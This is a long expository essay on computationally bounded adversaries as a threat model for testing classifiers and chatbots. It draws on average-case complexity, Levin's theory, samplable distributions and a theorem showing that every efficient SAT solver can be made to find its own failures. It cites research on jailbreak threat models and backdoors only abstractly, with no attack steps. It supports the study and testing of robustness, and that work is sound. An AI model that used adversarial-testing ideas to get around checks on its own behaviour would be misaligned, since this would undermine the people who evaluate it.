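# Computationally bounded adversaries as a threat model for testing learning systems

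## Threat models, test inputs and limits on computation

A computationally bounded adversary is an attacker, real or imagined, who can carry out only a stated amount of computation. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in their survey *Average-Case Complexity* that every definition of security in cryptography requires that any efficient algorithm trying to break the scheme succeed only with very small probability. An attacker with unlimited time could break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying all 2^128 keys, but cryptographers don't count that as a flaw because no one has that much time.

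One proposal applies this reasoning to testing learning systems, which are programs such as image classifiers and chatbots that get their behaviour from training data instead of hand-written rules. Under the proposal, testers may ignore a system's failures on inputs that could in principle be written down but that no process with realistic computing power would ever produce. The proposal draws on an argument by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that real inputs come from efficient processes. Judging the proposal requires some definitions and a little complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems need.

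### What the adversary may do

A threat model states what an adversary knows, can do and wants, and testers judge a system against it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness needs a threat model even where nobody is worried about attackers, because without one the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, if the threat model doesn't rule it out, anyone can "break" a classifier by flipping bits in its memory. The adversary's goal may be narrow. The makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The usual convention is that the attacker knows everything about the system except perhaps a small, replaceable secret such as a key.

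Attack success rates from different threat models aren't comparable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the examples of a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training and triggers later, and a visual patch that makes a system do its task badly. Their success rates measure different risks.

Threat models often leave out computing power, though it is a capability like any other. The taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems. These concern the training data, its labels, the model, the test data, the source code and query access, but not processor time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) does include computational effort, along with knowledge and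 limits on alteration.

A limit on how far an attacker may alter an input is easily confused with a limit on the attacker's computation. Research on image classifiers mostly uses the first kind. Starting from a natural image x, the attacker may submit x′ only if some distance between x and x′ is at most ε. In a common version, no single pixel may change by more than ε. This definition leaves out the work of finding x′ and assumes the attacker already has the worst one within the allowed distance. A limit on computation instead allows any input, however odd it looks, that some process within the budget can produce. An imperceptible alteration that takes a thousand years to find therefore satisfies the alteration limit but exceeds the compute limit. A blank screen takes almost no computation to produce, so it is within the compute limit, but it differs too much from any photograph to satisfy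 the alteration limit.

A threat model can limit the attacker's inputs, the attacker's computation, or both. For language models, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed limiting the attacker's computation, measured in evaluations of the model. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, restricted how unnatural the text may look and counted the arithmetic operations an attack uses.

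Distinguishing limits on alteration from limits on compute resolves an apparent disagreement between two papers. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), if two defences are otherwise equal and an attack takes one second against the first and ten against the second, robustness has not increased. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that defenders should aim to make attacks require enough effort to deter realistic attackers. They borrow the idea of a "work factor", the effort needed to breach a system, from classical security. Under an alteration limit, the 2018 paper is right, because a slower search doesn't remove the bad input. Under a compute limit, the computation an attack needs does matter, but ten seconds is within any budget worth considering, so the slower defence still fails. The difference starts to matter when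 it is more like ten seconds against ten thousand years.

### What a test measures

An input generator is any process, hostile or not, that produces the inputs a system receives. A roadside camera is one, and so is a spammer's script. Formally a generator G is a randomized algorithm: it takes random bits and outputs an input. The failure set F contains the inputs on which the tested system gives a wrong or unacceptable output. A test estimates the quantity

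Pr[G outputs a member of F],

with the probability taken over G's random bits. The theory of average-case complexity has the same shape. There, as Bogdanov and Trevisan describe it, an algorithm counts as efficient for a problem and a distribution when its "bad" inputs, those on which it runs too long or answers wrongly, have low probability under that distribution.

If the true probability of failure is p, a tester who draws m inputs from G sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is roughly mp when mp is small. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. If m tests produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/m. A million clean tests are therefore consistent with about three failures per million inputs,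 or three thousand failures a day on a service that handles a billion inputs daily.

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, by Goodfellow and Papernot, describes testing as running the system in several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave over a very broad range of circumstances. Testing has a long-standing weakness compared with verification. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but someone who needs security wants to know that at most n exist, which no number of test results can show.

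When the threat model limits how much an input can be altered, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst damage a permitted alteration can do, and a certificate, meaning a mathematical proof about the model, gives an upper bound. Schwinn and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard in most practical cases, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or add heavy computation, and they leave a wide gap between the two bounds. Both problems are worse for language models, so evidence of robustness for large systems comes mostly from testing.

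### Three demands on a system

With G and F in hand, one can ask three quite different things of a system.

- Perfection: F is empty. This is the same as safety from an unbounded adversary, one that can find any input that exists, whatever the cost of finding it.
- Fixed-distribution robustness: Pr[x is in F] ≤ ε when x comes from one particular distribution D. Ordinary accuracy on a test set estimates this.
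- Bounded-adversary robustness: Pr[G outputs a member of F] ≤ ε for every generator G within a stated compute bound.

Perfection implies robustness to bounded adversaries. That in turn implies robustness on a fixed distribution D, as long as some generator within the bound can produce D. How much bounded-adversary robustness requires in practice depends heavily on how "within a compute bound" is defined, and it can be defined in more than one way.

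### Bounds on computation

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps on inputs of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list takes polynomial time, but trying every n-bit string does not, since there are 2^n of them. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps and 2^n is about 10^30. Theorists use "efficient" to mean polynomial time, but this is a rule of thumb, because an algorithm that takes n^50 steps also runs in polynomial time and no computer could finish it at n = 100.

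Circuit size is a more concrete measure. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which performs an elementary operation such as AND or NOT on one or two bits. Its size is the number of gates. For example, 99 exclusive-or gates are enough to determine whether a 100-bit string has an odd number of ones. A generator is a circuit that turns random bits into an input. Blanc, Koch and colleagues call the output distribution of a generator with s gates a size-s distribution (*Samplability makes learning easier*, 2025).

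A uniform algorithm is one program that handles every input length. A circuit handles only one length, so each length needs its own circuit. Each circuit can contain advice, meaning information that the designer built in and that the circuit could not have computed within its own bound. Advice is often harmless, as when a fast primality test for 32-bit numbers includes the constants 2, 7 and 61, which someone has already checked are sufficient. But it can also be absurd, as *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) illustrates. A hash function maps strings of any length to strings of a fixed length, so two different inputs must share an output, which is called a collision. A short, fast program that prints a collision therefore always exists, because the collision can be hardwired into it. For a good hash function, nobody can write that program down, because nobody knows a collision.

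Requiring a system to withstand every circuit within a size bound can amount to requiring that it never fail. Blanc and colleagues observe that, for any non-empty set, a circuit whose size is proportional to the input length n can memorize one member and output it every time. If the bound admits all circuits of that size, a single failing input is enough for the system to fail the test. Rogaway addresses a similar problem for hash functions, where a collision exists even if nobody knows it, by asking theorems to include an explicit procedure for turning any known attack on the larger protocol into a collision. Blanc and colleagues instead allow each generator a limited number of memorized points. A circuit of size s can hold about s/n of them, so a million gates can store about 10,000 points when n = 100.

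A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find any input that f maps to the same value, except with tiny probability. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, since recovering the primes from their product seems hard. The existence of one-way functions is a strong assumption, because proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved efficiently. One-way functions matter for testing because they make it possible for a failure to be easy to recognize but infeasible to find.

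Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced what researchers now call probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its usual form, the learner receives random examples with correct labels and must, with high probability, output a rule that errs rarely on further examples from the same source. Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles of S types in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the unseen types make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn, with probability at least 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, 2,921 draws are enough, whatever the proportions, to be at least 99% sure that any types still unseen make up less than 1% of the urn.

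Valiant allowed the distribution of examples to be arbitrary, and Blanc and colleagues stress that this includes distributions no efficient generator could produce. The input source in standard PAC learning is therefore in effect an unbounded adversary, even though the learner has to be efficient. However, a PAC learner is evaluated on the same distribution that supplied its training examples, while a finished system tested against bounded adversaries has to cope with every generator within the computational bound, including those that had no part in its training.

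### A system with 2^50 failures

Suppose a system takes 100-bit inputs and fails on 2^50 (about 10^15) of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible ones. A uniformly random test hits a failing input with probability 2^-50, so a million tests have roughly one chance in a billion of finding any. An unbounded adversary submits a failing input every time. Whether a bounded adversary can find one depends on how the failing inputs are arranged, which the counts don't determine.

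Suppose first that the system fails exactly when the first fifty bits are all zero. Random testing would have passed this system, but a two-line program that outputs fifty zeros followed by anything makes it fail every time. The same failure can happen without malice. If those fifty bits come from a sensor that reads zero when unplugged, a loose cable will always produce an input in F.

Now suppose the system fails when the first fifty bits of f(x) match a certain pattern, where f is a one-way function that spreads its outputs evenly and no method finds a match faster than trial and error. The failure set is about the same size as before. An adversary who knows f and the pattern needs around 2^50 evaluations of f, which take thirteen days at a billion evaluations a second. This adversary would almost certainly fail in one hour and almost certainly succeed in two months. A threat model for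 an actual system therefore needs a numerical limit on computation. "Polynomial time" doesn't provide one, because it describes how running time grows with n, and this system has n = 100. The search time also depends on what the searcher knows. A tester who doesn't know f and must run the whole system, at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 3.6 million years for the same search.

Alternatively, the failures may be scattered with no pattern. An adversary starting from nothing can again only guess. But anyone who finds or receives one failing input can store its 100 bits, a simple form of advice, and replay the input indefinitely.

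### When a compute bound is useful

A bound on the generator's computation is useful in a threat model if it meets three criteria. The bounded class must include whatever will produce the system's inputs (coverage). Testers must be able to check that the system meets the threat model's requirement (testability). That requirement must also be easier to meet than perfection, since otherwise the bound doesn't help (gain).

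Perfection has complete coverage and, by definition, no gain. Fixed-distribution robustness is easy to test and often achievable, but its coverage is poor wherever inputs change or somebody chooses them, as spammers choose their messages. Bounded-adversary robustness might or might not combine the strengths of both. The criteria conflict, because a higher bound covers more of the processes that could produce inputs but also brings the requirement closer to perfection.

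The requirement is hard to test at any bound because it covers every generator in the class, and a tester can run only a few. Goodfellow and Papernot give the standard warning that a model that withstands a quick attack may fail against one that uses more computation. A tester with less computing power than the bound allows may also be unable to produce some of the relevant inputs. Coverage must still take priority over ease of testing, because a test that omits inputs the system will encounter in use has little value, however little computation it takes.

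## Levin's argument that real inputs come from efficient processes

A tester who leaves some inputs out of a test needs a reason to think they won't turn up in use. For inputs that would take too much computation to produce, the usual reason is an argument with roots in Leonid Levin's work. It has four steps:

1. Some process produces every input that a system receives.
2. Every real process amounts to an efficient computation, possibly one that uses random bits.
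3. Therefore, if efficient computations almost never produce inputs in a system's failure set, those failures will almost never happen.
4. Therefore a test may ignore them.

### Who argued what

In *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986), Levin wanted a way to tell which NP problems (those whose solutions are quick to check) are hard on typical inputs and not only on the worst ones. The paper ends by comparing such problems to "fair games" between suppliers of questions and answers, both limited to polynomial time and random bits. It doesn't go as far as claiming that the world is such a supplier.

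Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989), in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, proposed extending the theory to every distribution that an efficient randomized algorithm can sample from. Goldreich, in *Average Case Complexity, Revisited*, states his belief that the real world is a feasible randomized process, and that everything anyone encounters is therefore a sample from such a process. Bogdanov and Trevisan suggest a possible reason why NP-hard problems often look easier in practice than in theory, which is that the hard instances may be so difficult to generate that nobody encounters them.

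The application to testing also began with NP problems. *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) takes up Watanabe's framework for testing algorithms claimed to solve such a problem efficiently on average. Applying the argument to classifiers and chatbots also requires treating the inputs on which one trained system fails as the theory's "hard instances".

Impagliazzo (1995) gives a version of this argument in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. He imagines a world called Heuristica, where some instances of NP problems are intractable but NP problems are easy on average under every samplable distribution. A schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one he can't solve in a month. Impagliazzo then supposes that the real world isn't hostile enough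 to do infeasible work "just to give us a hard time", but he questions this at the start of the next paragraph ("Or is it?").

The remark about real life combines two reasons for optimism. Nobody is trying to make natural inputs hard, and natural processes lack the computing power to find hard ones. A spammer does try to find hard inputs, so only the limit on computing power helps against one. People can also select unusual inputs without malice. In Impagliazzo's example, a chip designer wants the smallest circuit that computes some function, and uses an algorithm to check whether a candidate circuit is correct. A checker that works on most circuits is little use to the designer, because the smallest circuits may be the ones on which it fails.

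The argument also requires the failure set as a whole to be improbable, not just each input in it. Every sequence of 100 fair coin flips has probability 2^-100, so a tester who dismissed each improbable string separately would rule out every possible outcome.

### Computable and samplable distributions

Levin's theory covered only the P-computable distributions. A distribution over n-bit strings is P-computable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take any string x and return the total probability of all strings up to and including x in dictionary order. This is easy for fair coin flips. For example, 0110 is the seventh of the sixteen four-bit strings, so the total is 7/16.

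A distribution is samplable if an efficient randomized algorithm can produce strings with the right probabilities. Every P-computable distribution is samplable, because an algorithm can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use binary search to find the string at which the running total of probabilities passes it. But some samplable distributions are probably not P-computable. Finding the probability that a generator outputs x from m random bits requires counting how many of the 2^m settings of those bits produce x, and an efficient generator doesn't guarantee efficient counting. *Polynomial time samplable distributions* shows that computing these probabilities is exactly as hard as #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions. Even approximating them is at least as hard as NP. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, the samplable and P-computable classes are the same only if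 every #P problem can be solved in polynomial time.

*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) gives an example of a distribution that is samplable but not P-computable, assuming one-way functions exist. Let f be a one-way function, choose x at random and output the pair (f(x), x). Sampling takes one evaluation of f. Suppose someone could also compute the running totals efficiently. Given only y = f(x), they could subtract one total from another to get the probability of all pairs that begin with y followed by a 0. If this is positive, some x′ with f(x′) = y begins with 0. Otherwise, every such x′ begins with 1. They could then fix that bit and find the next one the same way, until they had a complete x′. This would invert f efficiently, contradicting the assumption that f is one-way.

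Researchers disagreed about which class of distributions was right. *Average Case Completeness* (1991) says its technical condition on distributions is "usually satisfied in practice". Ben-David and colleagues thought P-computability might be too restrictive, and showed that if one-way functions exist, some samplable distributions are very far from every P-computable one. But they also suspected that samplable distributions were too complicated. Goldreich, in *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity*, holds that the samplable class certainly contains all natural distributions, and that it isn't clear whether the P-computable class does. Samplability is the relevant notion for a threat model, because a camera or an attacker only has to produce inputs, not calculate their probabilities.

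Dropping the compute restriction would bring back the demand for perfection. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a proof by Li and Vitányi that, for one particular distribution, doing well on average implies doing well on every input. This distribution gives more probability to strings with shorter descriptions. If an algorithm A fails on any n-bit input, then "the first n-bit input on which A fails" is a short description of a failing input, so that input gets a noticeable share of the probability. Sampling from this distribution would require exhaustive searches like the one in that description. No efficient process can do this, so the premise that real processes are efficient rules the distribution out.

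### The Impagliazzo–Levin theorem

In this theory, every problem is paired with a distribution of its instances. A pair is complete for a class if every pair in the class reduces to it, so that an algorithm that solves it efficiently on average yields one for each of the others. Levin proved that a tiling problem is complete for NP problems with P-computable distributions. An instance specifies a set of legal tile types, with letters at their corners, and a random row of matching tiles. The task is to extend the row to a full square in which all neighbouring tiles match.

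Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, proved that every problem that is complete for P-computable distributions is also complete for all samplable ones. So if any efficient generator produces typically hard instances of some NP problem, then the tiling problem is also typically hard on instances produced by a few random choices. This ruled out the possibility that all NP problems are easy on simple distributions while one-way functions still exist.

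The proof converts an instance from an arbitrary sampler into a question that looks uniformly random. Goldreich's survey builds it up from easy cases. Suppose that a sampler S turns m random bits r into an n-bit instance x, and that it has 2^ℓ equally likely outputs, scattered among the 2^n strings in no usable pattern. Suppose also that a solver is available that works on most uniformly random questions. The procedure is then:

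1. Pick a random hash function h that shortens n-bit strings to ℓ + 7 bits.
2. Compute v = h(x) and give the solver the pair (h, v) with this task: find random bits r and a solution y such that h(S(r)) = v and y solves the instance S(r).
3. Check whether y solves x. If it doesn't, start again with a new h.

The task in step 2 is an NP problem, because anyone can check a proposed r and y quickly. It asks for a solution rather than a yes or no, but the argument still holds because Ben-David and colleagues had shown that if deciding whether solutions exist is easy on average, so is finding them.

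The procedure depends on choosing the right hash length. Bogdanov and Trevisan use seven spare bits, which keep the chance that another possible instance shares x's hash value below 1/128, so S(r) is almost certainly x itself and y solves the right instance. Seven bits are also few enough that the solver still works on most of the pairs (h, v) that arise. These make up about 1/128 of all pairs, so a solver that fails on one in a million random pairs fails on at most about 128 in a million of these.

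With ℓ = 40 and a 30-bit hash, about a thousand instances would share each value, so the solver would usually return a solution to the wrong one. With an 80-bit hash, only about one pair in a trillion could arise from the sampler, so a solver that fails on one random pair in a million might fail on every pair the sampler can produce.

When the outputs aren't equally likely, h may have to distinguish x from a huge number of rarer instances. Suppose x has probability 2^-ℓ, so 2^(m−ℓ) settings of the random bits r produce it. The procedure then adds a second random hash function, g, and accepts only those r for which g(r) equals one chosen value. If g outputs about m − ℓ bits, roughly 2^ℓ settings remain, and on average about one of them produces x. That leaves few enough candidates for h to single out x, given a few bits of slack.

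Finding ℓ means computing the probability of x, which is the intractable counting problem again, so the procedure guesses ℓ instead. The guess is right about once in m + 1 tries. Because the procedure checks every solution against x, a wrong guess only wastes time.

### Instances much harder than their generator

Impagliazzo and Levin remark that if the complete problems are easy on average, nobody can generate, in time t, NP instances whose complexity is more than some fixed power of t. This is because a generator that runs for t steps defines a samplable distribution. The hashing procedure turns each of its outputs into a question whose length is at most a power of t, and the solver typically answers in time polynomial in that length. A generator might still produce a harder instance by luck, but as Impagliazzo explains, Levin's definition of "easy on average" requires instances to be rarer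 the longer they take to solve, so the person posing problems never has more than a polynomial advantage over the person solving them.

The theorem depends on a condition that is probably false, so it is not evidence that real inputs are easy. If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers assume, then the complete problems are hard on average and efficient generators can produce very hard instances.

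For testing, the result mainly shows that the choice of the samplable class isn't arbitrary, because for NP as a whole, typical instances can be hard under samplable distributions exactly when they can be hard under simple ones. The result doesn't extend to a single trained system, because the proof works by rewriting the input, while an image classifier has to classify the photograph it is given. Good performance on random pixels doesn't guarantee good performance on photographs. Whether one solver can work for all distributions is a separate question.

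### Problems that are hard for others

In about a second, a generator running on a laptop can pick two random 1,024-bit primes, multiply them and output only the product. No known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in any reasonable time, even though the generator had them when it produced the output.

Impagliazzo and Levin warn against using the generator's uniformly distributed random bits as the problem's input, because those bits determine the primes and make factoring the product trivial. Impagliazzo and Levin credit Ben-David and colleagues with the underlying distinction between generating problems that are hard for someone else and generating problems that are hard for oneself.

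Someone who can generate hard problems might not be able to generate them along with their solutions. In Pessiland, another of Impagliazzo's imaginary worlds, some problems are hard on average but there are no one-way functions. The schoolteacher there can pose problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't solve them either. If he had a procedure that produced hard problems along with their solutions, someone could invert it to recover the random bits used to generate a problem, and then use those bits to compute the solution.

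The prime-number example implies that a test input can be easy to compute and still impossible for any efficient system to get right. Suppose an attacker emails a malicious program in an encrypted archive. The attacker knows the correct label, but the mail filter has no feasible way to work it out, however well it was trained. At best, the filter can flag archives it can't open. Requiring robustness to every efficient generator is therefore reasonable only if declining to answer doesn't count as a failure.

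### Objections to the premises

The most serious objection concerns advice, the information built into a generator. An attacker might take a year to find one failing input and then send it in a microsecond. Trained models are a larger example. Fortnow treats a network's weights as advice because training often takes months, while the finished model responds in seconds or minutes. He says the latest models have about a trillion parameters and take inputs of about a million tokens. Every message a spammer writes with such a model benefits from months of data-centre computation.

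The natural reply is to count the computation needed to produce a generator's advice as well as the computation needed to use it. A stored failing input then counts for as much computation as it took to find. This also excludes generators that nobody can actually write down, such as Rogaway's program with a built-in hash collision that nobody knows, because no real process has found the collision. But the search has to happen only once. After somebody publishes a failing input, everybody else can copy it without searching, so the limit should apply to the total computation of everyone who might look for failures and share them, rather than to that of a single attacker. Where nobody can estimate that total, a tester can instead allow each generator a limited number of memorized inputs, as Blanc and colleagues do.

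Evolution has also had about four billion years to run, and many human products come at the end of long chains of earlier work. Impagliazzo makes this point with his "Or is it?" Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve, so the second takes 3T in total to reach and the third takes 9T. The total triples with each round, and after twenty rounds it is about 3.5 billion times T. However, somebody has to spend all this time, so the chain shows how far solvers can fall behind, but it doesn't show how an input could arise without the computation behind it.

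The budget should therefore cover a process's whole history, and some failures would still take too many steps to find. A billion machines that each perform a billion steps a second for a century perform about 3 × 10^27 steps in total, or roughly 2^91. A failure that takes 2^128 steps to find would need about a hundred billion times more, but one that takes 2^50 steps is well within the budget. Counting the whole history makes the premise defensible, but it leaves testers with fewer failures they may ignore.

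Quantum hardware raises a different problem because some physical processes may be infeasible to simulate on ordinary computers. Impagliazzo noted in 1995 that quantum computers could in principle factor large numbers efficiently, and he deliberately left open whether "efficient" should refer to ordinary algorithms, circuits or quantum computers. The argument still holds if the bound refers to whatever kind of computation nature allows, but the choice of computational model affects which failures count as unreachable. A tester who ignores a failure because finding it requires factoring a large number is assuming that attackers don't have a large quantum computer.

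Finally, a polynomial bound sets no numerical limit for a single finite system. The Impagliazzo–Levin remark has the same weakness because it doesn't specify the power in "some fixed power of t". For a generator that runs for a billion steps, a power of 2 means that its instances need at most 10^18 steps, or about thirty years on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. A power of 5 raises the limit to 10^45 steps, which is too high to be a practical limit.

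The four steps of the argument don't depend on polynomials, though, so a tester can replace "efficient" with "within 2^91 steps" throughout. Theorems about polynomial time then no longer apply automatically, and someone has to work out their overheads for the sizes in question. Impagliazzo and Levin begin to do this in a footnote that treats each range of input lengths separately. They write that any given level of technology allows either cryptography or the ability to predict the output of any efficient source, but not both.

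### Samplability as a minimum condition

If real processes are efficient, every real distribution of inputs is samplable. This constrains very little about what the inputs look like, since email traffic, the output of a program that prints only zeros, and a stream of encrypted noise are all samplable. Goldreich presents the samplable class as a maximal model, wide enough to include everything that may occur in practice. That breadth also means that a system has to withstand many generators that nobody will ever build or run. Estimating how often a mail filter will fail next week still requires actual email.

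It may seem that a tester could get round this by training a model on real inputs and using it to estimate how likely each failure is. Fortnow's main theorem shows how badly this can go wrong. It concerns a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from uniformly random bits. Let D be the distribution of its n-bit outputs and U the uniform distribution. The theorem measures how poorly a model μ fits D by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

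KL(D‖μ) = E[log₂(D(x)/μ(x))], with x drawn from D,

which is the average number of bits wasted by encoding samples from D as if they came from μ. Suppose that circuits of polynomial size can compute μ's cumulative probabilities, and that μ gives every string at least some exponentially small probability. Fortnow argues that language models fit this description, because they compute a probability for each next token and never set it to zero. The theorem states that if μ fits D at least as well as U does, then μ is itself almost exactly uniform.

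The proof uses log₂(1/μ(x)), the surprisal of a string x under the model μ. If the generator's outputs had noticeably lower surprisal, on average, than uniformly random strings, then computing μ(x) would efficiently distinguish the two, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. Since μ fits D at least as well as U does, the average surprisal of the generator's outputs is at most n bits. The average surprisal of uniformly random strings is therefore at most n bits plus a negligible amount, which is possible only if μ is nearly uniform.

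With a 128-bit seed and 1,000-bit outputs, the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings. If different seeds give different outputs, each output has a true probability of 2^-128, but a model this close to uniform assigns a typical output a probability of about 2^-1000. More data wouldn't close this gap. Fortnow adds that even when a secret key would make a distribution computable, learning it from samples could amount to breaking the cipher.

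Suppose a system fails on exactly the strings this generator can produce. A tester who draws inputs from the trained model will almost certainly never see a failure and will estimate the failure rate at practically zero, while one who draws them from the generator will see a failure on the first try.

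## Testing one fixed system against every efficient generator

A tester who can't trust any single model of the inputs might require the system to do well on every samplable distribution. This requirement means different things depending on whether the designer sees the distribution before building the system.

### A solver for each distribution, or one solver for all

Let L be a yes-or-no problem with correct answer L(x) on input x, and let p be the success rate the tester requires. Both readings apply to all sufficiently long inputs.

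- Each distribution has its own solver: for every samplable distribution D, there is an efficient algorithm A with Pr[A(x) = L(x)] ≥ p when x comes from D.
- One solver covers every distribution: there is an efficient algorithm A such that, for every samplable distribution D, Pr[A(x) = L(x)] ≥ p when x comes from D.

Swapping the order of "for every" and "there is" makes a large difference. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a puzzle has a solution. A program that always answers yes is perfect on a generator that outputs only solvable puzzles, but wrong on every puzzle from a generator that outputs only unsolvable ones. The reverse is true of a program that always answers no. Each generator therefore has a trivial perfect solver, but neither of these programs works on both generators.

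Levin's theory concerns whether each distribution has its own solver. The hashing procedure of Impagliazzo and Levin doesn't give one solver for all distributions, because it writes the sampler into every question it passes to the tiling solver, so a different sampler gives a different algorithm.

A single deployed system has to cover every distribution. Spammers, for example, decide what to send after a mail filter has shipped. Retraining the filter every night gives them less time, but they can still adapt after each update. Even without spammers, designers often don't know the distribution of inputs, and it may change later. In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy...*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) give this as their reason for studying the stronger requirement.

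The definition comes from Kabanets's *Easiness assumptions and hardness tests*. Kabanets wanted to simulate randomized algorithms with less randomness and accepted mistakes that were computationally hard to find. Such a simulation "appears correct" to every efficient adversary. The resulting families of problems are called pseudo-classes. A problem is in Pseudo_p P if one deterministic polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least p on every samplable distribution, and in Pseudo_p BPP if one randomized polynomial-time algorithm does. This is bounded-adversary robustness with ε = 1 − p and "efficient" as the compute bound.

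Each generator is a single program that handles every input length. Circuits are excluded because a different one could be used for each length, with a failing input built in. A program of fixed length can't store a failing input for each of infinitely many lengths, so it has to compute them, and it isn't obvious that it can.

In Impagliazzo's hypothetical world Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average, but people may need a new solver whenever the inputs change. Gutfreund and colleagues describe a more convenient world, Super-Heuristica, where NP problems are still hard in the worst case but each has one algorithm that does well on every distribution an efficient process can sample. If real inputs come from efficient processes, people in that world could develop one good heuristic, translate every new problem into the one it handles, and never meet a hard instance again. Testers could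 then safely ignore the inputs on which the heuristic still fails.

### The theorem

Gutfreund and colleagues proved that Super-Heuristica doesn't exist. Their theorem concerns satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true. Each variable is either true or false, and the formula combines them with "and", "or" and "not". SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and every other NP problem can be efficiently translated into it.

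The theorem has a deterministic and a randomized version:

- If P ≠ NP, then NP is not contained in Pseudo_{5/6} P.
- If NP ≠ RP, then NP is not contained in Pseudo_{97/100} BPP. (RP contains the problems that some efficient randomized algorithm solves without ever wrongly answering yes, and with at most a limited chance of wrongly answering no.)

For any deterministic polynomial-time SAT solver, some efficient generator produces formulas on which the solver errs at least one time in six, at infinitely many input lengths. For a randomized solver, the guaranteed error rate is 3%. So if an efficient SAT solver were right 99% of the time on every samplable distribution, there would also be an efficient solver that is right on every input.

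### Using the solver to find its own failures

The proof builds the generator from the solver. Given a deterministic solver B that answers yes or no, the proof first converts B into a program S that searches for a satisfying assignment, a setting of the variables that makes the formula true.

Suppose B answers yes to

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3).

S then tries both values of x1. Setting x1 to true satisfies the first bracket and leaves the formula x3, while setting it to false satisfies the second bracket and leaves x2. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two shorter formulas is, so if B answers no to both, its three answers contradict each other. In this example, both noes are clearly wrong. With ten thousand variables, a tester might not know which answer is wrong, but at least one of the three must be.

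If B instead answers yes to one of the shorter formulas, S keeps that value of x1 and moves on to x2. Once every variable has a value, S checks whether the original formula comes out true. If it doesn't, B has answered yes to a formula that has no variables left and is plainly false, and S reports that one formula. S can therefore end in three ways:

- It answers yes and gives a satisfying assignment that it has checked.
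- It answers no, which happens only if B answered no to the original formula.
- It reports an error and gives at most three formulas, at least one of which B misjudges.

The next step is to write the solver's failure at each length n as a formula stating that "there is a satisfiable formula x of length n on which S does not answer yes". If P ≠ NP, this statement is true for infinitely many n, because otherwise S would solve SAT efficiently at all but finitely many lengths, and a lookup table could handle the remaining lengths.

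The statement is an NP statement because anyone who knows such an x can prove it by giving x and a satisfying assignment, and a checker can then confirm the assignment and run S on x. The Cook–Levin theorem, which established that SAT is NP-complete, turns any statement of this kind into a formula by describing the checker's computation step by step. The formula for this statement, Φ_n, is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true, and any assignment that satisfies it contains such an x and a satisfying assignment for x.

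This is why the proof needs S. The simpler statement "B is wrong about some formula of length n" might be true only because B answers yes to unsatisfiable formulas, and there is no known way to give every unsatisfiable formula a short, checkable proof that it is unsatisfiable.

Now run S on Φ_n, for a length n at which the statement is true:

1. If S reports an error, it also gives at most three formulas, and B misjudges at least one of them.
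2. If S answers no, then B answered no to Φ_n. But Φ_n is satisfiable, so B misjudges Φ_n itself.
3. If S answers yes, its satisfying assignment contains a satisfiable formula x on which S does not answer yes. Run S on x. If it answers no, B misjudges x. If it reports an error, it gives at most three formulas, including one that B misjudges.

In every case the procedure ends with at most three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one of them. Improving B doesn't prevent this, because a better solver is also a better tool for finding x.

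The one-in-six error rate comes from turning this procedure into a generator. The procedure produces formulas of either length n or the much greater length of Φ_n, so to output a formula of a given length, the generator runs it twice, once with that length as n and once with the smaller n whose Φ_n has that length. This leaves at most six candidates, and the generator picks one at random.

The 3% figure for randomized solvers reflects two further reductions. The misjudged formula has the required length only about half the time, and "misjudged" now means that the solver has less than a 51% chance of answering correctly, so it may err only 49% of the time. The product 1/6 × 1/2 × 49/100 is about 4%, which Gutfreund and colleagues round down.

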